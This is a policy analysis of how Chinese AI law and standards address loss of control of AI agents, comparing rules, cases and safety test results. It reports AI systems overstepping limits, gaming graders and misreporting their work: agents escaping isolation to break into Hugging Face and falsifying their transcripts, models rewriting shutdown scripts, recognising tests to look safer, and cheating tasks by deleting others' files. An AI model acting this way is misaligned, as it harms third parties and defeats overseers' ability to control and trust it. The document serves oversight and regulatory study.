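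In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official answering reporters names "behavioral loss-of-control" as a risk of agents, along with privacy leaks and unauthorised actions, and attributes these risks to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions. This is a notable change for an agency whose filing and assessment duties mostly depend on a service's influence over public opinion. However, the official's examples were phone assistants and cloud-based agents, and an assistant that sends a message without permission may count as out of control in this sense even if its user can switch it off at once.

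The Opinions are mostly about promoting agents. Safety is one of four areas of work, alongside technical foundations and standards, practical uses, and the growth of an industry around agents. The Opinions list 19 typical uses, from scientific research to public services. The official called the Opinions a concrete step in carrying out the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025, which set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of agents, new smart devices and similar applications by 2027.

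Wider use gives agents access to more computers, so the adoption target could increase loss-of-control risk unless safeguards keep up. The CAC official said that the Opinions set bottom lines and red lines, and that safety and controllability should be part of research and development, deployment and promotion. On paper, this covers earlier stages of AI development than the generative AI measures do.

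Xinhua calls the Opinions guidelines and reports no date on which they take effect. Some accounts say they have legal force from 15 July 2026, but that is the start date of the separate, binding measures on human-like AI. The two documents came out within weeks of each other, and guides such as The Legal 500 list agents and companion services together among the subjects of China's new "rules" for 2026, which may explain the confusion.

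The title of the Opinions also marks them as a policy opinion, and they implement another policy opinion. All three issuers had the power to make a departmental rule instead. A ministry that ignored the Opinions might have to answer to its superiors, but a company would face no penalty for ignoring them. It could still break other laws, for example if its agent leaked personal data.

### Guidelines for emergencies

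TC260 wants the system for preventing loss of control to include emergency response. It had already published practice guidelines for emergency response on 22 September 2025, covering how to classify AI security incidents, grade their seriousness and respond to them. AI Safety in China regards the guidelines as a foundation for AI emergency response but notes that they do not explicitly address frontier risks.

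Some of this would be useful in a loss-of-control incident, because a company that has already decided who may disconnect a server will act faster. But a response normally starts when somebody notices the problem, and the models in Framework 3.0's examples hid their actions or disabled the means of stopping them. A plan for such an incident would need records the model cannot alter and a shutdown method it cannot access.

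Like the frameworks, the practice guidelines are voluntary. The table lists what each document calls for, and none of them creates penalties for companies.

| Document | Issued by | Who should do what about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 (2024) | TC260 | Authorities register highly capable systems; users in key fields have emergency controls |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | TC260 and the computer emergency response centre | Everyone involved keeps AI under human control, with measures suited to the grade of risk |
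| Emergency guidelines (2025) | TC260 | Organisations classify, grade and respond to AI incidents |
| Agent Opinions (2026) | CAC, planning commission and industry ministry | Officials promote agents and keep them controllable from development onwards |
| Framework 3.0 (2026) | TC260 | Companies build in safety at every stage; officials improve rules, standards and monitoring |

### How much official statements prove

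These documents, especially Framework 3.0, are strong evidence that Chinese regulators are aware of loss of control and don't see it as a purely foreign concern. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise reports that policymakers in Beijing had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American developer Anthropic were warning about.

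The evidence on how much priority the risk receives is more mixed. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to AI Safety in China, the think tank ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought loss of control was unlikely in the near term. It also tested coding models for misuse and found that most had inadequate safeguards against users who wanted help with cyberattacks. Framework 3.0 may reflect a change of mind over the following year. The two positions are also compatible, since a model can disable a shutdown script without being close to general intelligence.

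The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, used stronger language in November 2026, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Four days later, just after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short record of the meeting adds little detail.

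There is only limited evidence so far for the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 suggestion that the framework could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. In September 2024, Framework 1.0 described AI seizing control from humans, but the national test standard that took effect fourteen months later contains no test for this. The human-like AI measures of April 2026 do not cover it either. TC260's ideas may take longer than that to become standards or regulations, particularly when they concern behaviour that testers are still learning to measure.

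AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, describes plans for more standards that would cover AI from development through deployment and address the possibility of it escaping human control. The reports give no timetable. Standards that begin at development could set pass marks in tests for the behaviour that Framework 3.0 describes, such as resisting shutdown. They would bind a company that uses its model only internally if they were mandatory, or if a law or rule required such companies to meet them.

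## Whether service rules reach control risk: four cases

Framework 3.0 describes models that resist shutdown and break out of test environments, but it is only advice. A company with such a model would have to follow the binding rules, and their effect depends on who runs the model and for whom. Four cases cover most of the possibilities. One is a break-in that happened in the United States in July 2026, and the other three are hypothetical.

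| Case | Duty and when it arises | Who has the duty | What officials would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that only its developer uses | No filing or assessment; general network security at all times | Developer, as a network operator | Nothing routinely |
| Agent that breaks into an outside system | Report within four hours of detection if the damage is large enough | Operator of each damaged network | Damage, likely cause, possible attacker |
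| Filed chatbot that behaves differently when tested | Assessment and filing before launch; correction of illegal output afterwards | Service provider | Good test results |
| Open weights that others run as an agent | Filing or registration if someone offers a public service | Each public provider, and perhaps the developer | Public services, but not private copies |

### A model that only its developer uses

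Suppose a company in Beijing has trained a model that can do much of its engineers' work, and nobody outside the company uses it. The company gives the model access to source code, passwords and several thousand processors, and uses it to write and test code for the next model.

The 2023 generative AI measures exempt private use, so the company does not have to assess the model, file it or tell anyone that it exists. The measures also give officials little power to ask about the internal model. Article 19, in AGORA's copy, requires providers to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms, but only for inspections of generative AI services. If the company also runs a public chatbot, inspectors may ask where the chatbot's training data came from, and could learn about the internal model if it had generated some of that data.

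The measures do not define "the public". Pi and colleagues report that in practice filing applies to any programming interface that users can access. A company might still give its model to a few dozen business partners for several months and call this private testing. The measures set no number of users at which such a test becomes a public service.

The more general Cybersecurity Law still applies, because Article 2 covers building, operating, maintaining and using networks in China, including the company's internal network. The company must protect that network and keep logs. This helps somewhat with control risk, because a password that is hard for a thief to steal is also hard for a model to steal. But a company could meet these duties without testing what its model does when something blocks its task.

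### An agent that breaks into another company's system

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that only OpenAI staff used. In its first notice about the break-in, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure how good the models were at hacking. It later said it had never meant to release the research model. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

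METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as set and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them, and the main aim of the attack was to learn how that program worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

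The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. Its figures are approximate because its data lacked some of the activity and the transcripts were so long that it had to use unreliable AI tools to read them. METR also did not check OpenAI's account of events.

An earlier sign came on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Another agent reached the internet on 26 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity later that month. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A security alert led to the discovery on 19 July, three days after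 Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

If the developer had been Chinese, the generative AI measures would not have covered the training or the test, since neither was a service to the public. But the CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, issued in September 2025 and effective that November, might have applied. China Law Library's translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, says they cover those who build or operate networks in China or provide services through them. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* (Woo and Chen, 2026) explains that this includes most companies with a computer network, whatever their industry. The measures define incidents to include harm from software defects and "other factors" as well as from attacks, so an incident does not require a human attacker.

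An ordinary company must report to the provincial CAC office within four hours of detecting a serious enough incident, and that office then has one hour to inform the national CAC. A company that operates critical infrastructure has only one hour to report. The first report can cover only the systems involved, the damage and the company's response. Within 30 days of dealing with the incident, the company must also send an analysis of what caused it, who was responsible and what the company has learned.

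But many incidents fall below the threshold for reporting. Woo and Chen list the criteria most relevant to ordinary companies:

- disruption of essential services for more than 100,000 people, or for over 30 per cent of the population of a prefecture-level area;
- a leak of important data that poses a relatively serious threat to national security and social stability;
- a leak of more than one million people's personal information;
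- direct economic losses of more than five million yuan.

The break-in might not have met any of these criteria. According to OpenAI, the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and did not affect OpenAI's products or its customers' data. The loss criterion is the easiest to meet, because OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs and had to secure its systems. METR alone used about US$400,000 in computing credits on its investigation, more than half of the five-million-yuan threshold. But Woo and Chen do not explain whether repair and investigation costs count as direct losses. A company that lost control of hundreds of agents might therefore have to report it only if repairs cost enough.

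The four-hour deadline would also have come late, because Chinese law counts it from detection, and the security alert came 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. A regulator could argue that detection happened in late May, when one team saw what the agents were doing, but there was hardly any damage to report then.

A Chinese report would have listed possible attackers, the route of the attack and the weaknesses it exploited. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to also establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The 30-day analysis could include these details, but the measures do not require them.

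A company must also tell the police at once if it suspects a crime. A Chinese platform in Hugging Face's position would have done so, because the attack would have looked like any other intrusion. China's Criminal Law punishes negligence only where it expressly says so, and its offence of breaking into computer systems requires intent. The police might therefore have found nobody to prosecute, since there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in.

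An administrative penalty would be more likely. The Cybersecurity Law forbids both organisations and individuals from intruding into other people's networks. The Administrative Penalty Law generally exempts a company that can prove it was not at fault, but a company that had missed warnings for weeks would struggle to prove this. The incident measures allow lighter penalties, or none, for a company that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time, so a developer has some reason to report an incident.

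### A filed chatbot that behaves differently when tested

In the third case, a company has assessed its chatbot, passed the provincial office's tests and received a filing number. Its test results are genuine. But the chatbot can often detect tests, and it behaves worse in ordinary use.

The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence that models adapt to what they believe about a test, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, so many continued the attack for days. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they gained nothing by continuing. The incident shows that a capable model can reason about its examiner at length and act on its conclusions, even when they are wrong. It does not show that a chatbot would hide banned content from Chinese officials, because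 the agents were working on hacking tasks and the main model was unusually persistent.

Such a model would make the sampling problem in the Chinese test standard worse. Suppose it behaves dangerously in one answer out of every 1,000 when it believes that it is in ordinary use, but never when it recognises a test. Without any recognition, 1,000 independent questions have about a 63 per cent chance of revealing the behaviour. If the model recognises 95 per cent of the questions as a test, the rate that the tester can observe falls to one in 20,000:

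0.001 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.00005

The chance of finding the behaviour in 1,000 questions is then about 5 per cent. The tester would need 20,000 questions to get back to 63 per cent, and no number would be enough if the model recognised all of them.

The law gives officials little to act on until something goes wrong in public. Under the 2022 algorithm rules, they can revoke a filing that a company obtained by submitting false papers or hiding facts, but this company did neither. If the chatbot later produces illegal content, Article 14 of the generative AI measures requires the provider to stop it, retrain the model and report the matter. That duty does not apply if the chatbot falsely tells a user that it has run a safety check, unless the false statement is itself illegal. Article 13 requires a "safe, stable, and sustained" service. Officials might stretch this to cover the false statement,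 but the article's stated aim is to ensure that people can use the service normally.

Officials could still do a lot under existing law. They could use the chatbot through ordinary accounts for several weeks, give it realistic work and compare the results with the company's report. They would need enough time, skilled staff and computers that let them watch how the model used its tools.

### Open weights that others run as an agent

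In the last case, a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights. Thousands of people download them, connect the model to email, web browsers and programming tools, and leave it to work on its own.

A company that offers the agent to the public is a provider and must file or register it. A company that uses the agent only among its own staff has the same exemption as the developer in Beijing, even if the agent can reach the company's production systems. A hobbyist who runs it on a home computer is not a provider.

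The developer's position is less clear. The deep synthesis rules also require suppliers of the underlying model to file, but Han Kun Law Offices (汉坤律师事务所) explains that the filing still concerns the service that uses the technology. A developer that only uploads a model file may not know of any such service. Large developers usually also offer their own chatbot, so officials will often have reviewed a version of the model, but with the developer's safeguards in place and perhaps without the tools that other people later add.

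China had a mild version of this case in early 2026, when the open-source agent OpenClaw spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. Central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises over data security concerns, according to Zhang and colleagues. The national computer emergency response centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. A state-backed industry alliance advised organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut them down if they behaved abnormally.

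The authorities therefore acted quickly without using the filing system. But they restricted bodies that the state already controls and only advised everyone else. The danger was also easier to deal with than in the Hugging Face case, because people could stop using OpenClaw.

OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the capabilities of its agents soon. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites assessments that placed the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models in mid-2026. Counting from the July incident, that lag would mean comparable Chinese models appear between October 2026 and March 2027. This is a rough estimate, and the real gap may be longer because OpenAI's research model was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models in the test.

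Suspending a service, the strongest sanction in the generative AI measures, would not stop copies of the model from running on other people's computers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that cloud companies and other suppliers of computing power should watch for signs of an AI system copying itself. Limits on exporting model weights are another possibility, but other agencies would have to enforce them, and such limits would not stop anyone inside China from running the model.

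### The argument from inheritance

The cases support an argument that the tools the CAC took from internet law make control risk hard to regulate. The argument has five parts:

- **Object:** the rules deal with what a service shows people, while control risk depends on what a system does.
- **Trigger:** filing and assessment duties depend on a public service and usually on its influence over opinion, so a dangerous private system does not bring them on.
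- **Timing:** the main check takes place around launch, after the developer has trained, tested and perhaps used the model.
- **Test method:** companies assess answers to questions, which reveal little about how an agent behaves during a long task.
- **Staff expertise:** officials have more experience in judging content than in investigating AI systems that evade control.

In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao similarly describes the earlier measures as focused on content safety, algorithms and data protection, with little guidance on agents. Zhao lists the 2026 document on agents as one of three meant to fill such gaps, but it is only a policy opinion.

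The gaps in object, trigger and timing are legal, and the authorities could close them by amending the rules. The gap in staff expertise is one of capacity. The test method is both a legal and a capacity problem, because the standard prescribes the wrong kind of test for this risk and a better one would be hard to run. The incident-reporting measures are an exception to the whole argument. The CAC issued them too, but they build on network security law and apply whether or not a system has public users, so the agency has inherited more than content control.

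### Adding control risk to filing

One reply is that officials can change what companies must file, and this largely answers the objection about what the rules regulate. Pi and colleagues describe the filing system as "regulatory scaffolding", a structure to which officials can keep adding requirements, as they have done for generative AI and labelling. The CAC could ask companies how their systems behave when using tools, what access the systems have and how to stop them.

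For filed services, this would need only modest amendments. TC260 could add evasion of human control to its list of 31 risks, building on its 2024 standard's warning about deceptive and self-copying AI. The CAC could then add a matching section to its self-assessment template. It should also state in Article 17 of the generative AI measures that assessment covers a system's actions. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the in-person stage of model filing, so without this change a company might dispute a demanding new test.

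Defenders of the system's test method can reply that model filing already examines the model itself. Pi and colleagues write that algorithm filing deals with a service's effects on users, while model filing deals with the technical capability and "controllability" of foundation models, the large models on which companies build many products. The test standard partly supports this reply, because it requires companies to test answers before any filter has changed them. But in this context "controllability" mostly means control over training data and output. Model filing shows that officials can demand access to a model for testing, but not that the existing test is suitable for control risk.

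The Hugging Face incident suggests that a test for control risk should include long tasks with no legitimate solution and record whether the model stops, asks for help or breaks a rule. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that used an unusually large amount of computation for reasoning caused most of the trouble. The model should also be unable to alter the test records, since agents that can falsify their own transcripts could make a bad result look good.

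Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require developers to test their models for catastrophic risks. The break-in happened during a safety evaluation with reduced safeguards, so requiring such tests without also setting standards for isolating the models would mean more companies running dangerous experiments on poorly protected computers. The amendment should cover both the test and the environment it runs in, and independent testers should be able to repeat part of the test without warning the developer.

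### Requiring private developers to take part

Adding to what a filing must contain does not help if the developer never has to file. General cybersecurity and criminal law partly fill this gap. They cover intrusions, the most visible damage, whether or not the system has public users. The incident-reporting measures could have applied to the Hugging Face attack, and a victim could have gone to the police. But these laws deal with network security and with harm that has already happened. They do not require a developer to check, before using a model, whether it would try to escape from its test environment.

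The April 2026 measures on human-like AI show that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can write a trigger that does not mention public opinion. Like the CAC's December 2025 draft, however, they apply only to services for the public. To cover the developer in Beijing, the authorities would have to limit the exemption for private use in Article 2 of the generative AI measures or write a separate rule. A State Council regulation would be safer. The CAC might instead rely on the new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, but it is doubtful whether that article supports new duties for private developers.

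The amendment would also need to define which private systems it covers. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would be easy to apply, but if it counted only the first stage of training, it would miss improvements made later. Prabhakar and colleagues point to DeepSeek's R1 model, which showed that training after the first stage could produce strong reasoning. The rule could therefore combine computing power with tests of what the model can do, and cover weaker systems if a developer gives them broad access to its own network.

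Developers would object that the exemption lets them do research without asking permission. A high threshold would answer most of this objection, because it would affect only a few companies. California has already taken a similar approach. Zhang and colleagues report that its 2025 law requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing dangerous capabilities, including the possibility that a model evades its developer's control. The law covers these developers because of the kind of models they develop.

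For open weights, the simplest change would be to make publication itself trigger regulatory requirements. The developer would have to test the model as others will use it, with common tools attached and after attempts to remove its safeguards. Officials would have to see the results before publication, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

### Checking a model before launch

The CAC can issue rules quickly, but this does not solve the problem of timing. The agency published its draft on human-like AI on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The final measures came into force on 15 July, 200 days after the draft. The CAC also leaves itself room for revision. Library of Congress' *China* (2023) notes that the generative AI measures kept the word "interim" in their title even after the agency finalised them.

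This speed helps when a rule is outdated, but a new rule can still put the check too late in a model's development. OpenAI's agents set up the message board for the attack on 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. No legislative procedure could produce a rule in three days, so the relevant duties would have to exist already and apply during training and internal use.

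Zhang and colleagues propose that the authorities require "frontier safety policies", in which a developer decides in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do if a model reaches them. A developer might promise to cut off a model's internet access and call in outside testers once the model can break into well-protected computers. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI has a related mechanism of short evaluations at set points, which can depend on training compute or the stage of development. A Chinese rule could require an assessment before a powerful model first receives tools, another before wide internal use, and a fuller one before release.

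The incident-reporting measures would also need an amendment to cover near misses. A developer should have to report when a system gets round its isolation, contacts other systems without permission or interferes with monitoring, even if it causes no financial loss. Under such a rule, a Chinese developer in OpenAI's position would have had to report an incident in May. Reports should identify the model, what it had access to and the safeguards in place, because officials could not otherwise tell a model's own actions from an ordinary hacking attack.

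A duty to report would not have guaranteed an earlier response. The OpenAI staff who saw the first signs had not made clear to the managers handling the July outage how important those signs were, and a regulator might also have filed the report without acting on it. Unless developers monitored their agents and decided who could stop a training run, the duty would only produce records of problems that nobody had understood.

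### Who could judge the results

The last reply, which is partly right, is that steering outputs has built some skill in alignment, or making a model act as its developers intend. Chinese companies have had to make models refuse some requests without refusing too many, and to retrain them when banned answers recur. They have learned to search for failures and change a model's behaviour through training, which are both useful skills for reducing control risk.

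But companies have most of this skill, and it concerns models' answers more than their actions. During a training run that contributed to OpenAI's research model, the model increasingly tried to search for hidden files and probe the limits of its tools, and training then reinforced these attempts. Someone reviewing chatbot answers might not have noticed. To find such a problem, someone has to examine long records of the model at work and understand what the training rewarded. This reply is therefore only partly right, and it holds better for developers than for the regulator.

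Even the existing standard may be hard to enforce. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* and doubts in an introductory note that officials can enforce the stricter provisions, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how fast they update their models. More paperwork on control risk could make enforcement harder.

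Inheritance from internet law only partly explains the shortage of expertise. OpenAI has no such inheritance, and it still missed the early signs. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI, received about 1,300 transcripts from the company, and could not read everything themselves. A regulator with a background in industrial policy or policing would face much the same difficulty unless it hired people with the right training.

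An amendment could at least give such people access. Article 19 of the generative AI measures already obliges providers to give inspectors technical help and data. The CAC could extend it to powerful private models, name outside evaluators who may take part, and require developers to hand over transcripts and training records after an incident. OpenAI invited METR voluntarily and kept the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. A Chinese rule could make access compulsory, but the authorities would still have to pay for the specialists and computing power to examine the records.

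## What tests of Chinese models and company conduct show

Outside testers can examine Chinese models without legal power over the companies, because developers sell access to their models and many publish the weights. The test results offer a rough check on whether content rules shape what companies work on. If they do, Chinese models should have stronger safeguards against harmful output than against loss-of-control risk, and this gap should be wider than in foreign models. Chinese law can't explain a gap that is the same everywhere.

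China's official tests concentrate on banned content, such as incitement and discrimination, while independent testers mostly measure misuse, such as whether a model will help someone make a chemical weapon. A company can reduce both in similar ways, by training the model to refuse and adding filters. But the official list of 31 risks has little on weapons or hacking, so better refusals of requests for help with these are only indirect evidence that the content rules had an effect.

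### Concordia AI's risk indices

The broadest set of results comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that does AI safety research, consulting and policy work. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, which covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

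In each area, Concordia runs benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Some measure what a model can do, such as exploiting a software flaw. Others measure how safely it behaves, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests. Concordia combines the resulting capability and safety scores into a risk index, which is higher for more capable models and lower for safer ones.

The table gives the main safety results from the first report. A jailbreak is a trick for getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

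| Benchmark | What it measures | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | Resistance to 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| SciKnowEval | Refusal of harmful biology requests | 40% of models refused over 80% | 35% refused under 50% |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusal of harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused over 80% | 35% refused under 20% |
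| SOSBench-Chem | Refusal of harmful chemistry requests | 30% of models refused over 80% | 25% refused under 40% |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

Safeguards against misuse were therefore patchy in 2025 across Chinese and foreign models taken together. Only MASK, which measures honesty, relates to control risk, and only indirectly. Concordia treats honesty as an early warning because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. But a model could break out of a test environment and then truthfully describe how it did so. The benchmarks also use different scales, so the low honesty scores do not prove that safeguards against loss of control lagged behind those against misuse.

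Over the year before the report, the highest loss-of-control index reached by any model rose by 50 per cent. The increases were 38 per cent for biological risks, 31 per cent for cyberattacks and 17 per cent for chemical risks. Because these measures track the highest index reached so far, they can never fall, and one unusually risky model can raise them.

The index can also rise when models behave no worse than before. For example, a simplified index might multiply a model's capability score by the share of safety tests it fails. A model that scores 40 and fails 30 per cent of the tests has an index of 12. If its successor scores 60 and still fails 30 per cent, the index rises by 50 per cent, to 18. Concordia found a similar pattern. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were far more capable than other models but only about as safe.

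Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026 looked at safeguards separately. According to Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. This fits the first half of the prediction. However, Concordia's platform covers developers worldwide, so the finding does not show that the gap between the two is wider in China.

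Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. More capable models or changes to the tests in the new version could explain much of this. The August figures are a reason to worry about the overall level of risk, but they are weak evidence about whether companies neglect loss-of-control risk in favour of content.

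### Chinese and foreign models compared

The 2025 results for individual model families partly fit the prediction. Models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen family became riskier and then safer in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Concordia did not report the same recovery in loss of control. But Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology, and Concordia singled out Grok, from the American company xAI, for a sharp increase in loss-of-control risk. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low-risk in all four areas.

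American companies differ greatly on control, even though they work under the same national law. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a 25-scenario benchmark for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Because two American companies can differ this much, a difference between one Chinese and one American model would be weak evidence about the effect of regulation.

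Reviews of company policies also find that control is a weak point outside China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies and found that the industry's weakest area was existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. No company scored above C-. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its survey. Those two companies' grades may partly reflect how little they disclose. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from developers' own documents, which mostly offered research directions instead of concrete measures against loss of control.

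Both Chinese and American models have escaped from test environments. The American security firm Frontier Security found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government environment for testing hacking skills, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Similar breaches had already involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

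The comparison is weakest for models that only their developers use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a review of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but at no Chinese company. METR concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

### DeepSeek's model with and without guardrails

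DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test one of its models, and the results cover both misuse and control. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor, with GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot, and with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. DeepSeek and Concordia agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia tested the model through its programming interface, with and without extra guardrails, and had no access to its inner workings.

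Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 per cent of the relevant cases, compared with 12 per cent with guardrails. TC260 describes this behaviour in Framework 3.0. Although the model sometimes resisted shutdown, it showed only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods, which limited its ability to escape.

The model's safeguards against misuse were substantially better than the previous version's, but they were not strong. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's defences, its safety score fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

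Guardrails therefore helped against both kinds of risk, and they cut the rewriting of shutdown scripts by 70 per cent. This suggests that work on public services can also help with control. But a developer's own engineers, and anyone who downloads the weights, can run the model without those guardrails. The protection is most reliable in the public service, where China's binding rules also apply.

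The 40 per cent figure is uncertain. Concordia found that the model often recognised it was being tested, especially in the benchmarks for shutdown resistance and for misbehaviour by agents. The figure could be too low if recognising a test made the model behave better than usual, or too high if the model treated the scenario as fiction and did something it would not do in real work.

Awareness of being tested had recently become common in Chinese models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the research lab Neo Research found that this awareness had risen from near zero to almost the level of American models within a few months. The models included Kimi K2.6 and an earlier version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Trends in safety scores over this period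 may therefore partly reflect models getting better at spotting tests.

### What companies do without a legal duty

Companies' voluntary work is another sign of their priorities. Some of it concerns control, but the most specific public measure, Moonshot's, concerns misuse.

| Step | Who took it | Misuse or control |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 companies | Both, in general terms |
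| Staged release of GLM-5.3, September to October 2026 | Z.ai | Potentially both |
| Work on reward hacking by agents, reported October 2026 | DeepSeek | Control |
| New safety department, reported October 2026 | ByteDance | Unclear |
| Removal of cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Moonshot | Misuse |
| Convention on AI agents, November 2026 | 20 organisations | Mostly security and industry growth; a little on control |

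Companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai) endorsed the 2024 commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists their promises, including dedicated safety teams, rigorous testing, more transparency and research on the safety of agents and robots. The organisers asked them to report on their teams and test data by 15 March 2025. The commitments put less emphasis on thresholds for dangerous capabilities than the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, which three Chinese firms signed. A company could therefore keep its promises without deciding what behaviour would make it stop training a model.

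Few companies publish their test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine models had results published by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have tested many of the others without publishing the results, since the filing system requires testing for public chatbots.

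Moonshot made a more concrete change to Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyber-related data from the training material and from the environments where the model learned by trial and error, but kept the model's general coding skills. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

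This measure targets people who would use the model for attacks. It could also limit the damage from a model that escapes control, since a model with weaker hacking skills is less able to break into other systems, but it does not make the model more likely to accept shutdown. The measure also followed some legal pressure, as the government had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier.

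Z.ai's staged release is relevant to both risks. Wagner and Lindblad reported it on 10 September, and the weights were public by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A delay of several weeks gives a developer time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model. How much the delay helps against control risk depends on whether anyone uses it to watch the model work as an agent.

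ByteDance's department is harder to classify, because a safety department at a company that runs video and news apps could spend most of its time on content. DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is clearer evidence that a company is paying attention to control. An agent that learns to fool its scoring program has begun to pursue something other than what its developer wanted, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face. Developers also have a commercial reason to fix this, since customers do not want a coding agent that only appears to finish the job.

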